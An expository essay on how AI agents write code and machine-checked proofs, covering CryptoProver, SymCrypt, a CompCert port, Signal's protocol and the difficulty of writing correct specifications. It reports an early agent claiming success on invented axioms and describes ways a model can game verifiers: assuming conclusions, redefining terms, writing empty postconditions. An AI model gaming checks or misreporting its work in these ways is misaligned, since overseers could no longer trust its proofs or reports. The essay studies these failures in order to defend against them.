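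In a real forest, the department would miscount. If it added a few too many prey, it could not remove them, and under the same equations the two populations would cycle around the equilibrium. The theorem allows the minimums to equal the equilibrium values, and in that case even a small miscount would eventually take both populations below them.

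## Can AI write the code and the proofs?

Researchers who verify software with AI use much the same loop as Kabra and colleagues did with GPT-5. The model proposes a proof, the verifier reports what failed, and the model tries again.

### Propose, check, repair

Suppose a model has the specification of the maximum program and must write the code and the loop invariant for Dafny. Its first draft starts the candidate at 0, and the invariant requires only that the candidate be at least as large as every element visited so far. Dafny reports that it can't prove the result is an element of the list, so the model adds this condition to the invariant. Dafny then reports that the invariant may not hold when the loop begins, because 0 might not be in the list. The change to the proof has exposed a bug in the code, which the model fixes by starting the candidate at a[0]. Dafny accepts this version.

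Such messages are more informative than a failed test because they identify the condition that Dafny couldn't prove. But the model still has to guess whether the code is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the solver failed to prove a condition that is true.

Repeated attempts can make up for much of a model's unreliability. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks the key idea tends to fail in the same way each time. Much of the engineering therefore goes into making each attempt different from the last.

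*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a detailed version of the loop. A control program takes one module at a time and gives a coding agent the unfinished proofs, related information from other modules and notes on earlier failures. The agent edits the files, and the control program runs the verifier Verus. It accepts the result only if the result passes Verus, leaves no proof unfinished and passes eight further checks for cheating and damage to other modules. It disregards the agent's own claims of success. Sun and colleagues adopted this rule after an early version claimed successes that rested on invented axioms.

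The agent's work also got worse as a session grew longer and it reread more of its own output. The control program now starts each attempt in a fresh session and resets the session if progress stalls. If a module is too hard, a later attempt splits it into smaller lemmas. An attempt can also end with a machine-checked counterexample, which shows that the code does not meet its specification and no proof exists.

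### What benchmarks measured

The vericoding benchmark of 2025 gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and required both code and a proof for each. At least one model solved about 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The success rate was probably higher in Dafny than in Lean partly because Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to state, but the tasks also differed between languages.

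These percentages are already out of date. *SeVerus* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents rebuild proofs removed from public Rust projects, with a limit of $5 or four hours per attempt. In its first experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol substantially outperformed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the latest available version of the model behind VeruSAGE, until then the leading system for writing Verus proofs. The rest of the study therefore used GPT-6 Sol.

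Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how well AI can verify whole libraries. A typical task has a fixed specification and is mostly self-contained. In a production library, proofs in one file depend on specifications in many others, and someone has to invent most of those specifications. A model that solved every isolated task might still choose internal specifications that don't fit together. Since 2025 several groups have therefore tried the loop on software that people use, and those projects are better evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's path than any benchmark score.

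### A cryptographic library in 11.4 hours

Sun and colleagues chose curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal uses. A team had already verified it by hand. CryptoProver received the executable code, the contracts of the functions that other programs call, the definitions used in those contracts and a trusted library of arithmetic facts. It had to produce the internal specifications, the lemmas and their proofs.

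It ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and finished in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model fees, without changing the code. A fresh installation of Verus then reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors.

This result holds even if nobody reviews the internal specifications. Suppose the agent writes a lemma that is true but useless, such as "the result is a number". Verus will accept the lemma, but it won't help prove that the function adds two numbers correctly, so the proof of the top-level contract will fail. As long as the contracts, the definitions and the trusted library are fixed, the agent can't make its task easier by weakening the internal specifications.

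The original developers reported a focused effort by three people over five months, or 15 person-months. The comparison favors the AI, because CryptoProver started with contracts, definitions and a trusted library supplied by people. Sun and colleagues stopped the agent from reading the original proof, including in the project's version history, but a model's training data may have included a public proof.

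Their second experiment partly avoids this problem. CryptoProver verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no existing proof. People wrote the specification, following the internet standard RFC 8439. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that process several numbers with one instruction. ChaCha20 is a much simpler algorithm than elliptic-curve arithmetic, so this shows that the method transfers to another algorithm, but not that it can handle anything harder.

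### From Rust to Lean at Microsoft

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) applied AI to a larger body of code. They worked on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows, which Microsoft is gradually moving from C to Rust. Their tool Aeneas translates Rust into mathematical functions in Lean. Rust restricts which parts of a program may change a piece of memory at any moment, and Aeneas uses these restrictions to remove memory and pointers, which caused much of the work on seL4, from the translation.

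One of their examples comes from ML-KEM, the method for agreeing on a secret key that also appeared in Apple's proofs. It computes the remainder of *x* after division by 3329, for any *x* below 6658, without using division:

```
quotient := (x · 1290168) >> 32
x := x − quotient · 3329
```

The operation ">> 32" divides by 2³² and drops the fraction. The constant 1,290,168 is 2³²/3329 rounded up, so the first line estimates x/3329. For x = 5000, the first line gives 1.50, which becomes 1 when the fraction is dropped. The second line then gives 5000 − 3329 = 1671, the correct remainder.

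If a programmer had rounded the constant down to 1,290,167, the code would fail for only one permitted input, x = 3329. The quotient would be 0 instead of 1, and the function would return 3329 instead of 0. Each random test input would have a one in 6,658 chance of revealing the error.

Lean has to prove that the second multiplication doesn't overflow, that the subtraction doesn't go below zero and that the result is the remainder, and its tactics do this automatically. With the wrong constant, the last claim would be false, so it couldn't be proved. AI agents are useful for the many functions whose proofs need loop invariants and lemmas that tactics don't find.

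The whole project contains 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. It covers deployed code, such as ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, and experimental code for other algorithms. The work uncovered minor flaws in the deployed code. Ho and colleagues put the cost of AI-assisted proof at "a few dollars per line of Rust code".

Ho and colleagues describe the change in time more clearly than the change in cost. Early in the project, they needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, which speeds up polynomial multiplication. Now an agent takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify an additional algorithm, and people take a few days to review the work. Ho and colleagues decline to say how much of this change is due to AI, because their own tools improved greatly over the same period.

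People still designed and reviewed the specifications, which follow the official standards almost line by line. They also reviewed the statements of the main theorems and the descriptions of special processor instructions, which were transcribed from the manufacturers' manuals. Anyone who relies on the result must trust all of these, along with Aeneas and the Rust compiler. The proofs show that the code computes the right answers, but not that it avoids leaking secrets through how long it takes to run.

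### Porting a compiler and building an engine

Wang and colleagues built CompCert4Lean, a port of the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The port covers about 149,000 lines of Rocq. One expert directed many AI agents in parallel and completed the port in about six weeks, including all 4,908 proof obligations on the project's list.

The main difficulty was coordination, because if thirty agents build on a shared definition that turns out to be wrong, all thirty have to redo work. Wang and colleagues divided the compiler into 166 units based on its dependencies. Some agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and others checked the translations against the Rocq originals before the main work on the proofs began. The first review found 1,091 theorems that had lost their content in translation, and Lean would have accepted them without an error. Agents then rebuilt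 the proofs in parallel, and the expert guided further sessions on the proofs that remained unfinished.

The expert intervened 1,071 times. According to Wang and colleagues, 88.8 per cent of these interventions concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. The agents received very little mathematical help from the expert, but they had a complete human proof of the same theorem to work from. They still had to find new representations where Lean works differently from Rocq, but they already had the design of the compiler's intermediate languages and the explanation of why each step preserves the meaning of a program. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a very large proof when the ideas exist, but weak evidence that they could have verified CompCert from scratch.

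*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a project that had no finished proof of the same program to copy. A JIT engine translates a program into machine instructions while the program is running, and often makes those instructions faster based on predictions about how the program will behave. The engine is hard to verify because the code that eventually runs doesn't exist when the proof is written. The project's main goal was to prove memory safety, including for the optimised instructions the engine generates.

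AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine, its tests, the Lean models and the proofs in four weeks, with guidance from one researcher. Of 1,411 recorded changes to the project, 1,395 carry an agent's identifier. One agent worked alone for the first week of verification. It then became a coordinator, writing specifications and assigning groups of functions to other agents, usually about six at a time.

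The agents had help from an earlier verification project, whose approach the researcher asked them to follow, and from an existing formal description of x86 processors, which they adapted. They could also change the engine's design, which makes a proof easier than it would be for a mature engine that nobody wants to redesign. The agents wrote the specifications as well as the code and the proofs, so a reader has more to check than in the Microsoft work.

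### Signal and the proof about a compiled program

Signal Shot, one of two separate efforts on Signal's protocol, is a public project to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes it as a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Max Tegmark leads the work. The project uses Aeneas to translate the Rust code. The Beneficial AI Foundation lists the abstract protocol, models of the attacker and the security properties as the project's first stage.

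On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had proved key security properties of libsignal, Signal's reference implementation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the compiled machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, not the Rust source.

The properties concern how Signal changes its keys during a conversation. In a simplified version, each message has its own key, and the next key is H(k), where *k* is the current key and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each side deletes the old key. If a thief steals the fifth key, she can't work back to the fourth, so earlier messages stay secret, which is called *forward secrecy*. But she can compute every later key. To shut her out, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret and mix it into the next key. This recovery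 is called *post-compromise security*, and it works only if the thief no longer has access to the phone.

A program can lack both properties even if the design it implements has them. For example, a program might mistakenly compute every key from a constant, so that anyone who knew the constant could read everything. Most earlier proofs about such protocols covered only the design. DeepMind's proofs also cover PQXDH, the exchange that starts a conversation, and the Triple Ratchet, which changes the keys using both ordinary cryptography and cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

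An AI agent first drafted the specifications under human guidance. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every one. Agents also described in Lean what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. Teams of agents then wrote proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only when Lean had checked it against the approved specification. Because the proofs are about machine instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler, as with the last step of the seL4 proof, but one must still trust the description of the processor.

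The project has two kinds of security proof. A *symbolic* proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key, and considers everything an attacker could do with the messages under that assumption. A *computational* proof treats messages as strings of bits and shows that an attacker with realistic computing power has at most a tiny chance of success, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs consider only attackers without quantum computers. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the opening exchange against a future quantum attacker.

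Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the result is about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million" instead. The paper's figure is probably right for the whole development, since Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides it into just over 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine code. The machine-code part is about four times as long, which fits the researchers' remark that going from design to implementation makes such proofs far more complex.

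The four-week figure reported in the press comes from DeepMind's researchers. ETV Bharat quotes them as saying that the same task has historically taken expert teams years. If all nine of the paper's authors had worked full-time on the project for four weeks, that would be about eight person-months of labour, although others may have contributed. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the computing cost, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which relays reporting by Wired. Xataka adds that Signal's earlier verification work gave the team a head start.

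The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities. To test whether the system could recognise a faulty program, the team took two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago and put them back into separate copies of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, because a prover can also fail on a correct program. However, the test covered only two known bugs, both chosen by the team.

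Some of the coverage overstated the result. Tom's Hardware concluded that Signal is safe, and ETV Bharat's headline extended the result to WhatsApp. EconoTimes was more careful, explaining that the team verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, and that the proofs cover conversations between two people but exclude key generation. The proofs also don't cover group chats, backups, the phone's operating system or the app that displays messages. A proof about one compiled program applies to another company's app only if that app runs the same code.

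What the proof assumes about the basic cryptographic operations also matters. EconoTimes mentions "stated assumptions about cryptographic primitives", and every computational proof assumes that some operations are hard to break. But Libnanews' *Signal*, a less reliable source, reports that contracts and assumptions also stand in for the low-level cryptographic components. In that case the proof assumes that, say, the code for elliptic-curve multiplication returns the right answer, which is the kind of claim CryptoProver checked for curve25519-dalek. One can't simply combine the two results, because they use different tools and specifications, and one concerns source code while the other concerns machine code. A bug in the gap between them would resemble those Fonseca and colleagues found at the boundaries of verified distributed systems.

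The result is impressive even with these limits. In 2025 Bhargavan wrote that proofs covered only the core of SPQR, Signal's new mechanism for changing keys with post-quantum cryptography, and that verifying the full codebase was "still some distance away". A year later agents had connected a much larger part of the protocol to compiled code, though the full codebase still has no proof.

### How much cheaper proofs have become

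The projects all report large savings, but they compare different kinds of work:

| Project | With AI | By hand | What the agents could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek (Sun and colleagues) | 11.4 hours, $467 in fees | 15 person-months | contracts, definitions and a library of arithmetic facts |
| One more algorithm for SymCrypt (Ho and colleagues) | about a week, plus a few days of review | about six months for one layer of ML-KEM | official standards and much better tools |
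| CompCert in Lean (Wang and colleagues) | about six weeks with one expert | three person-years for the first version | the complete proof in Rocq |
| Signal (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | four weeks | years, according to DeepMind | Signal's earlier verification work |

At 160 working hours a month, 15 person-months is 2,400 hours, about 200 times as long as CryptoProver's run. But before the run began, people had written the contracts and the trusted library, and Sun and colleagues had built the system. An earlier campaign on the same library took another 52 hours and $1,452 in fees, and much of the final design came from its failures.

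A smaller project had a more modest speedup, measured over the whole job. Lean FRO reports an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects unsafe uses of references to data. The development came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, so the work went about four or five times as fast. The time without AI is only an estimate, but the comparison includes the human share of the work.

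AI therefore seems to have cut the cost of writing proofs by a factor of a hundred or more in favourable cases, but the cost of whole projects by much less. This would make sense if people still write the specifications, build the tools and do the review, since those tasks grow from a small share of the total cost to most of it as proofs get cheaper.

The costs per line support the same conclusion. Verifying SymCrypt cost a few dollars a line, which probably covers the agents' fees but not the experts' salaries. Even allowing for those salaries, this is far below the $127 a line that the seL4 team estimated for repeating their work. Cryptographic code is also easier to verify than an operating-system kernel in some respects, because its functions are mostly self-contained and follow a published standard.

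The proofs of a well-specified library took 11.4 hours, which is close enough to the afternoon that Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted for 2026 to support their forecast. No published case comes near that speed for the whole job, from a vague idea of what the software should do to a finished theorem.

### Size, concurrency and upkeep

If verification cost a few dollars a line for all software, a large company could afford to verify a whole operating system, since ten million lines would cost perhaps $30 million. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because ten million lines is about 600 times the largest body of ordinary code for which these projects report a line count, SymCrypt's 16,700 lines of Rust.

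The price may not hold, because in tightly connected code like seL4's, the number of things to prove can grow faster than the code. If 100 operations must each preserve 80 invariants, there are 8,000 obligations. With ten times as many of both, there are 800,000. Good design can avoid most of this growth by keeping parts of a system separate, but much existing software isn't built that way, and people would have to either rebuild it or pay for the harder proof. The length of a proof is also a poor guide to how much the method can handle. DeepMind's proof development is more than ten times as long as seL4's, which may partly reflect the level of detail in machine code and the agents' wordiness.

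Concurrency, where several threads of a program run at the same time and share data, is a further gap. If two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, and both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. The result depends on the order of the threads' steps, and two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A proof has to cover all of them, usually through an invariant that holds whichever thread runs next.

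Aeneas doesn't support concurrency, and it has only limited support for "unsafe" Rust, which programmers use to bypass the language's memory rules. Operating systems and databases contain a lot of both. *VerusWeave* (2026) begins to measure how well AI handles concurrency, by testing whether it can repair proofs of concurrent programs in Verus. But the production results above don't settle how well AI can verify concurrent or unsafe code.

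Upkeep may matter more than either, because useful software keeps changing. Ho and colleagues found that agents take over much of the tedious repair needed after each change to the code or the tools, but they give no figures. The best measurement comes from the CompCert port. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work to make the compiler produce faster programs while keeping its correctness theorem. On 29 small programs, running times ended up 11.7 per cent below those of the original CompCert with the Lean version and 2.3 per cent below with the Rocq version. On a set of larger standard programs, the gains were 6.9 and 2.2 per cent.

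This is weak evidence that Lean suits AI better, because some of the difference between the two versions existed before the agent started and there was only one campaign for each. The more useful finding is that an agent could repeatedly change a large verified compiler and repair the proof each time, completing 106 fully proved variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq. But the agent chose its own changes and could drop any whose proof looked too hard. Maintainers often can't do that, and nobody has yet reported how an agent handles a required change like the one to seL4's replies, which took a person-year of proof repair.

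Signal already keeps its proofs about the core of SPQR up to date. Bhargavan describes how they run automatically with every change to the code and raise an error if the change breaks an expected property, and how Signal's engineers maintain and extend them as part of their normal work. A proof about machine code is harder to keep current. Any change to libsignal, or even a new compiler version, can alter the instructions, and part of DeepMind's 5.3 million lines about the binary would then describe a program that Signal no longer ships. The agents could presumably redo that part, perhaps in days. How much of the proof survives a routine update, and how much work the repair takes, will determine whether Signal can ship a proof with every release or only has one for the version that DeepMind examined in November 2026.

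## Who checks that the specification is right?

AI has made some proofs so cheap that the specification is now the weakest part of the guarantee. VeriContest, for example, is a benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems, each with a Rust program and an expert-reviewed specification. When Xie, Pawagi and colleagues introduced it in *VeriContest* (2026), the best of ten models could prove about 14 per cent of the programs correct in a single attempt. Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved them all at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem, as Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). They used their own verifier and allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's own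 protocol.

The benchmark's specifications are in Verus notation, so Serbanuta and colleagues first had to restate them all in Lean. They validated 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications by running them on the benchmark's tests. This didn't work for the other 349, so they mostly relied on an AI agent to compare the new version with the original, and for 178 of them the comparison covered only a sample of 40. That comparison found no errors, but if nine of the 178 were wrong, the sample would miss all nine about one time in ten. The proofs were checked much more strictly, since Lean checked each one twice, the second time in a clean copy of the project.

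### Valid proofs that establish little

Vempaty and colleagues separate three things people may mean when they call AI-written code "verified": that the verifier accepts the proof, that the proof refers to the specification, and that the specification captures what the user asked for. A program can have the first property without the second, or the first two without the third.

Dafny accepts a function with no postcondition as long as it can show that the code always stops and never does anything like reading past the end of a list. Such a proof rules out certain crashes, but it doesn't show that the function returns the right answer.

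To measure how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the results. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 per cent had no postconditions, 3.4 per cent had postconditions that didn't use a definition from the specification, and 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that did.

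A proof can be meaningful without referring to a named definition, because a programmer can write the requirement directly into the function, for instance that the result equals 2x. A postcondition that does refer to a definition can still be empty if the definition is always true. The 94.7 per cent is therefore more informative than the 1.9 per cent, but it may reflect the system's instructions more than the model's tendencies, because the worked example in the prompt had no postcondition either. The example listed expected results for particular inputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and the program checks only when it runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting acceptance rates as a measure of quality, not the system.

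A proof that does refer to the specification can still establish too little. Vempaty and colleagues give a version of the maximum task in which the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and Dafny accepts the proof, although the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Vempaty and colleagues' system accepts a component as verified only if its postconditions refer to the specification. Even so, on one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) gave wrong results or otherwise failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. Weak specifications are the most obvious explanation, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests would produce the same failures, and the researchers did not determine the cause of each one.

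The programs that passed the tests give clearer evidence about the specifications. Of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had a proof and passed the tests, only 535 also passed VeriContest's checks on their preconditions and postconditions. In the other 781 cases, the model had apparently written a correct program but a specification that did not match the problem. If so, those programs were correct because the model wrote them to solve the problem, and the proofs did little to ensure their correctness.

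An incomplete specification may be tolerable when the programmer is trying to help. But Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to make it safe to run programs from an untrusted AI, which has no reason to do more than the specification requires. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, such an AI can write a program that returns 0 every time and still satisfies it.

### Unproved assumptions

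Verification tools generally let users accept a claim without proof, because people building a long proof need to postpone some steps. A model whose task is to satisfy the checker can use the same feature to assume the hardest step or even the conclusion, as happened in an early version of CryptoProver.

One false assumption can make a proof worthless. Suppose a proof about the maximum program assumes somewhere that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by *x* − *y* gives 0 = *x* − *y*, so any two numbers *x* and *y* are equal. The program's output therefore equals the maximum, whatever the program does. A precondition that no input can meet has the same effect without any extra assumption. For example, every program satisfies a specification that applies only to lists that are empty and also contain the number 5.

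Software can detect unproved assumptions much more easily than it can judge a specification. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other lemmas. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and the theorem's statement is byte-for-byte identical to the one their software generated. Xie and colleagues run Verus with an option that forbids unproved assumptions and stops it from trusting functions whose code it hasn't verified.

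An agent can also leave the text of a theorem alone and change what its terms mean. Mathlib defines the greatest element of a set as a member that is at least as large as every other member. If an agent redefines the term to require only membership, the theorem looks the same, but any member now counts as the greatest. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a system that rejects such redefinitions. The system then gives the finished proof to a second AI agent, which can't see the first agent's reasoning and looks for weakened statements and hidden assumptions.

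The choice of rule affects the results. On 100 tasks from existing Lean projects, several configurations that Lwin tested solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but only 88 to 96 when Lwin allowed nothing beyond the standard axioms. The lower scores don't show that the agents cheated, because some of the projects contain lemmas with unfinished proofs, and any proof that uses one of these lemmas is also incomplete.

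### Testing a specification

An audit of assumptions can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the right one. Nobody can prove that a specification matches a request in English, because the request has no exact formal meaning. People can still test the specification in several ways.

The most direct test is to run it on good and bad outputs. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that turns a postcondition into an ordinary program. The program takes an input and a proposed output, and reports whether the postcondition allows the output. For the list 5, 3, 7, where the right answer is 7, four possible specifications of the maximum program give these results:

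| Specification | 7 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The result is at least every element | allowed | rejected | rejected | allowed |
| The result is an element | allowed | rejected | allowed | rejected |
| The result is an element and at least every element | allowed | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Xie and colleagues obtained wrong outputs by having a language model write plausible but faulty programs, by making small automatic changes to correct programs, and by altering correct outputs directly. A typical problem had about 270 correct outputs and 2,600 wrong ones. The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions that human reviewers had missed. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 twice if the number isn't there. It didn't require each position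 to be −1 or at least 0, so it allowed −9 and −8 as an answer.

This is good evidence that the method works, but it depends on knowing the right outputs in advance. For VeriContest, they came from programs that online judges had already accepted. The tool also can't run some conditions about infinitely many cases, so people reviewed the 15 per cent of postconditions that it couldn't convert. And testing with a finite set of outputs will miss any requirement that none of them violates.

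Another way to test a specification is to put a known bug back into the code. A good specification should make the faulty version impossible to verify, as it did with the two Signal bugs that Chaudhuri and colleagues used. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* presents case studies from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, in which a formal specification distinguished the faulty code from its repair but the project's own tests could not. However, the person writing the specification may already know about the bug and can easily exclude it, so success with old bugs is weak evidence that the specification would catch faults nobody has seen yet.

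A specification may also fail to describe the program that people run. *From Specs to Apps* (Said and Morio, 2026) recorded the network messages and cryptographic operations of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web, and used a monitor to compare each step with a formal model of the protocol. The monitor detected security faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose. It also revealed undocumented differences between Signal's library and WhatsApp's modified version, so a proof about one may not hold for the other.

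The monitor covers only what it records, so it can't detect timing leaks or errors on paths the app never took during the test. It also checks whether a message is permitted but not whether the app ever sends it. Said and Morio had no existing model of WhatsApp, so they derived one from the app's behaviour. Such a model may include the app's mistakes as intended behaviour, so someone has to prove separately that it has the desired properties. Said and Morio proved authentication and the secrecy of the first key in a conversation.

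Ho and colleagues checked their SymCrypt specifications in two other ways. The specifications can run as slow programs, so the team compared their outputs with official test values. This would probably have caught the wrong rounding constant in the libcrux specification. The team also proved properties that a correct specification should have, for example that decryption undoes encryption and that ML-KEM's chance of failing to decrypt a message is below its claimed limit. Another proof showed that the pseudocode for the number-theoretic transform computes the mathematical operation that the standard describes only in words.

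Proving that the maximum program's result is unique is a small example of the same approach. Both 0 and 7 satisfy the weak specification for the list 5, 3, 7, so an attempt to prove uniqueness would fail and reveal the problem.

A bad specification can still imply the properties it should. For example, if a specification defines encryption as leaving the message unchanged, decryption still undoes encryption. Someone has to think of enough properties to rule out such cases, which takes much the same skill as writing the specification.

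Another check is to have two people write specifications independently and then try to prove them equivalent. If the request is for the position of the largest number in a list, one writer might require the first such position while the other allows any of them. For the list 3, 7, 7, counting from 0, the first specification accepts only 1 and the second also accepts 2. No proof of equivalence exists, so the user has to decide which she wanted. If each writer had an independent 10 per cent chance of overlooking a given requirement, both would overlook it only 1 per cent of the time. In practice the chance may be higher, because an unclear request can mislead both writers, and if the writers are copies of one AI model, their mistakes are hardly independent.

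All these projects still depend on people reading specifications at some point. The 60 faulty postconditions in VeriContest, about 6 per cent of the benchmark, suggest that experts overlook a fair number of gaps even when the problems are small and clearly described.

This difficulty also affects FlashProve, a tool for checking AI systems themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that the model a company serves to customers is the one the evaluator tested. The developers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean. But the protocol exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code, and the developers don't promise that the three agree. Someone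 has to review the Lean statements by hand, and the developers supply an interactive viewer to help.

### Specifications written by AI

AI can draft specifications, but it has been less reliable at this than at writing proofs. In the VeriContest evaluation, the best model wrote an adequate specification for 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier version of the benchmark. Newer models presumably do better, though these problems are much easier to specify than most real software.

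*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter essay from March 2026 by a formal-methods consultant, describes what happens when beginners ask AI to specify whole systems. One project had a rule for importing files. Let *P* mean that the policy permits unsigned files and *S* that the file has a signature. The AI's specification defined an import as allowed if P or S holds, and then gave two properties to check:

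- if neither P nor S holds, the import is not allowed;
- if S holds, the import is allowed.

Both follow from the definition alone, so they would hold no matter how badly the real system worked. The specification also contained an error that prevented it from running, so evidently nobody had run the check.

The consultant found similarly "obvious properties" in almost every AI-written specification. The value of formal methods comes mainly from subtler properties, which can fail because several computers act in an unexpected order or because something went wrong many steps earlier. Experts got more out of the models. One specialist had used AI to write a far more complex property, which states that a storage system never returns outdated data, but a complete specification of that system already existed in another language. Even with explicit instructions, the consultant and a client couldn't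 get Claude to write a good property stating that something must eventually happen.

The essay acknowledges that it might be obsolete within months. The VeriContest work lends this caution some support. Opus 5.5 restated 239 specifications for Serbanuta and colleagues, and their checks found no errors. But the model was translating from one formal notation to another, which doesn't test whether it can work out what a user wants from a vague request, where the consultant's beginners needed help.

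June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, two of the researchers behind the seL4 proofs, similarly warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. The same article cites Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, and the article doesn't explain where the flaws were, but his experience is consistent with the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems.

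### Where "cause no serious harm" falls

Much of the software in these examples has an independent standard of correctness. ML-KEM has an official definition, and a contest problem has a judge that accepts or rejects answers. It is much less clear what one could compare a specification of safe AI behaviour with. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, an essay from 2021, distinguishes three possibilities:

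- *Formally specifiable safety*: people will write down what safe behaviour is and find a form that a computer can use.
- *Informally specifiable safety*: people will state it mathematically or philosophically, but won't find such a form.
- *Nonspecifiable safety*: people will never manage to write it down.

Formal verification applies directly only to safety properties that can be formally specified. According to the essay, where that boundary falls depends partly on engineering effort, since a formal version that takes ten times as much work may never get built.

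The computer scientist Stuart Russell sketches a theorem in his book *Human Compatible* that would establish that a machine's behaviour is very likely to be close in value, for humans, to the best behaviour possible. The theorem has the form of a mathematical statement, but no verifier could use it without a definition of value for humans.

"Cause no serious harm" has the same difficulty. One could write that, for every action *a* the system may take,

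Pr(H | a) ≤ ε,

where *H* is the event that serious harm results and ε is the largest acceptable probability. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications of this form. But someone still has to define *H*. They must decide which harms are serious, how far into the future to look, and whether to count a harm that would have happened anyway. They must also find a way to permit surgery, which injures the patient in order to help her.

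Engineers can formalise some parts of *H*, such as the near mid-air collisions that ACAS X is meant to prevent. *H* as a whole can at best be specified informally today, because people can discuss what it covers and agree on many examples but can't give a verifier a complete definition.

The methods for testing specifications also become weaker when the specification defines harm. To test the definition on example outcomes, people have to label each outcome as good or bad, and they will disagree about many of them. Past accidents can serve as known bugs, but the harms that worry AI safety researchers most have never happened. One could prove that the definition forbids killing, but a system that refuses every request would also satisfy that definition. Two committees could write separate definitions and compare them to find disagreements, but they would have no official standard for settling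 them. Expert reviewers would have no published algorithm for harm to compare the definition with line by line.

Advocates of provably safe AI mostly avoid having to define safety in general by proposing narrower rules. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, and Omohundro describes a DNA synthesiser that makes only the sequences on a biosafety board's list. If developers deployed AI-written verified code in place of neural networks, as Tegmark proposes, each program would need only its own specification.

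These rules can be specified formally, or nearly so, which makes them a much more promising target. But showing that they are enough to prevent serious harm takes an informal argument. If engineers identify ten ways to cause a disaster and prove that an AI can't use any of them, the AI might still use an eleventh. The postcondition that allowed −9 and −8 had the same weakness, but here there may be no judge or reference program to reveal it.

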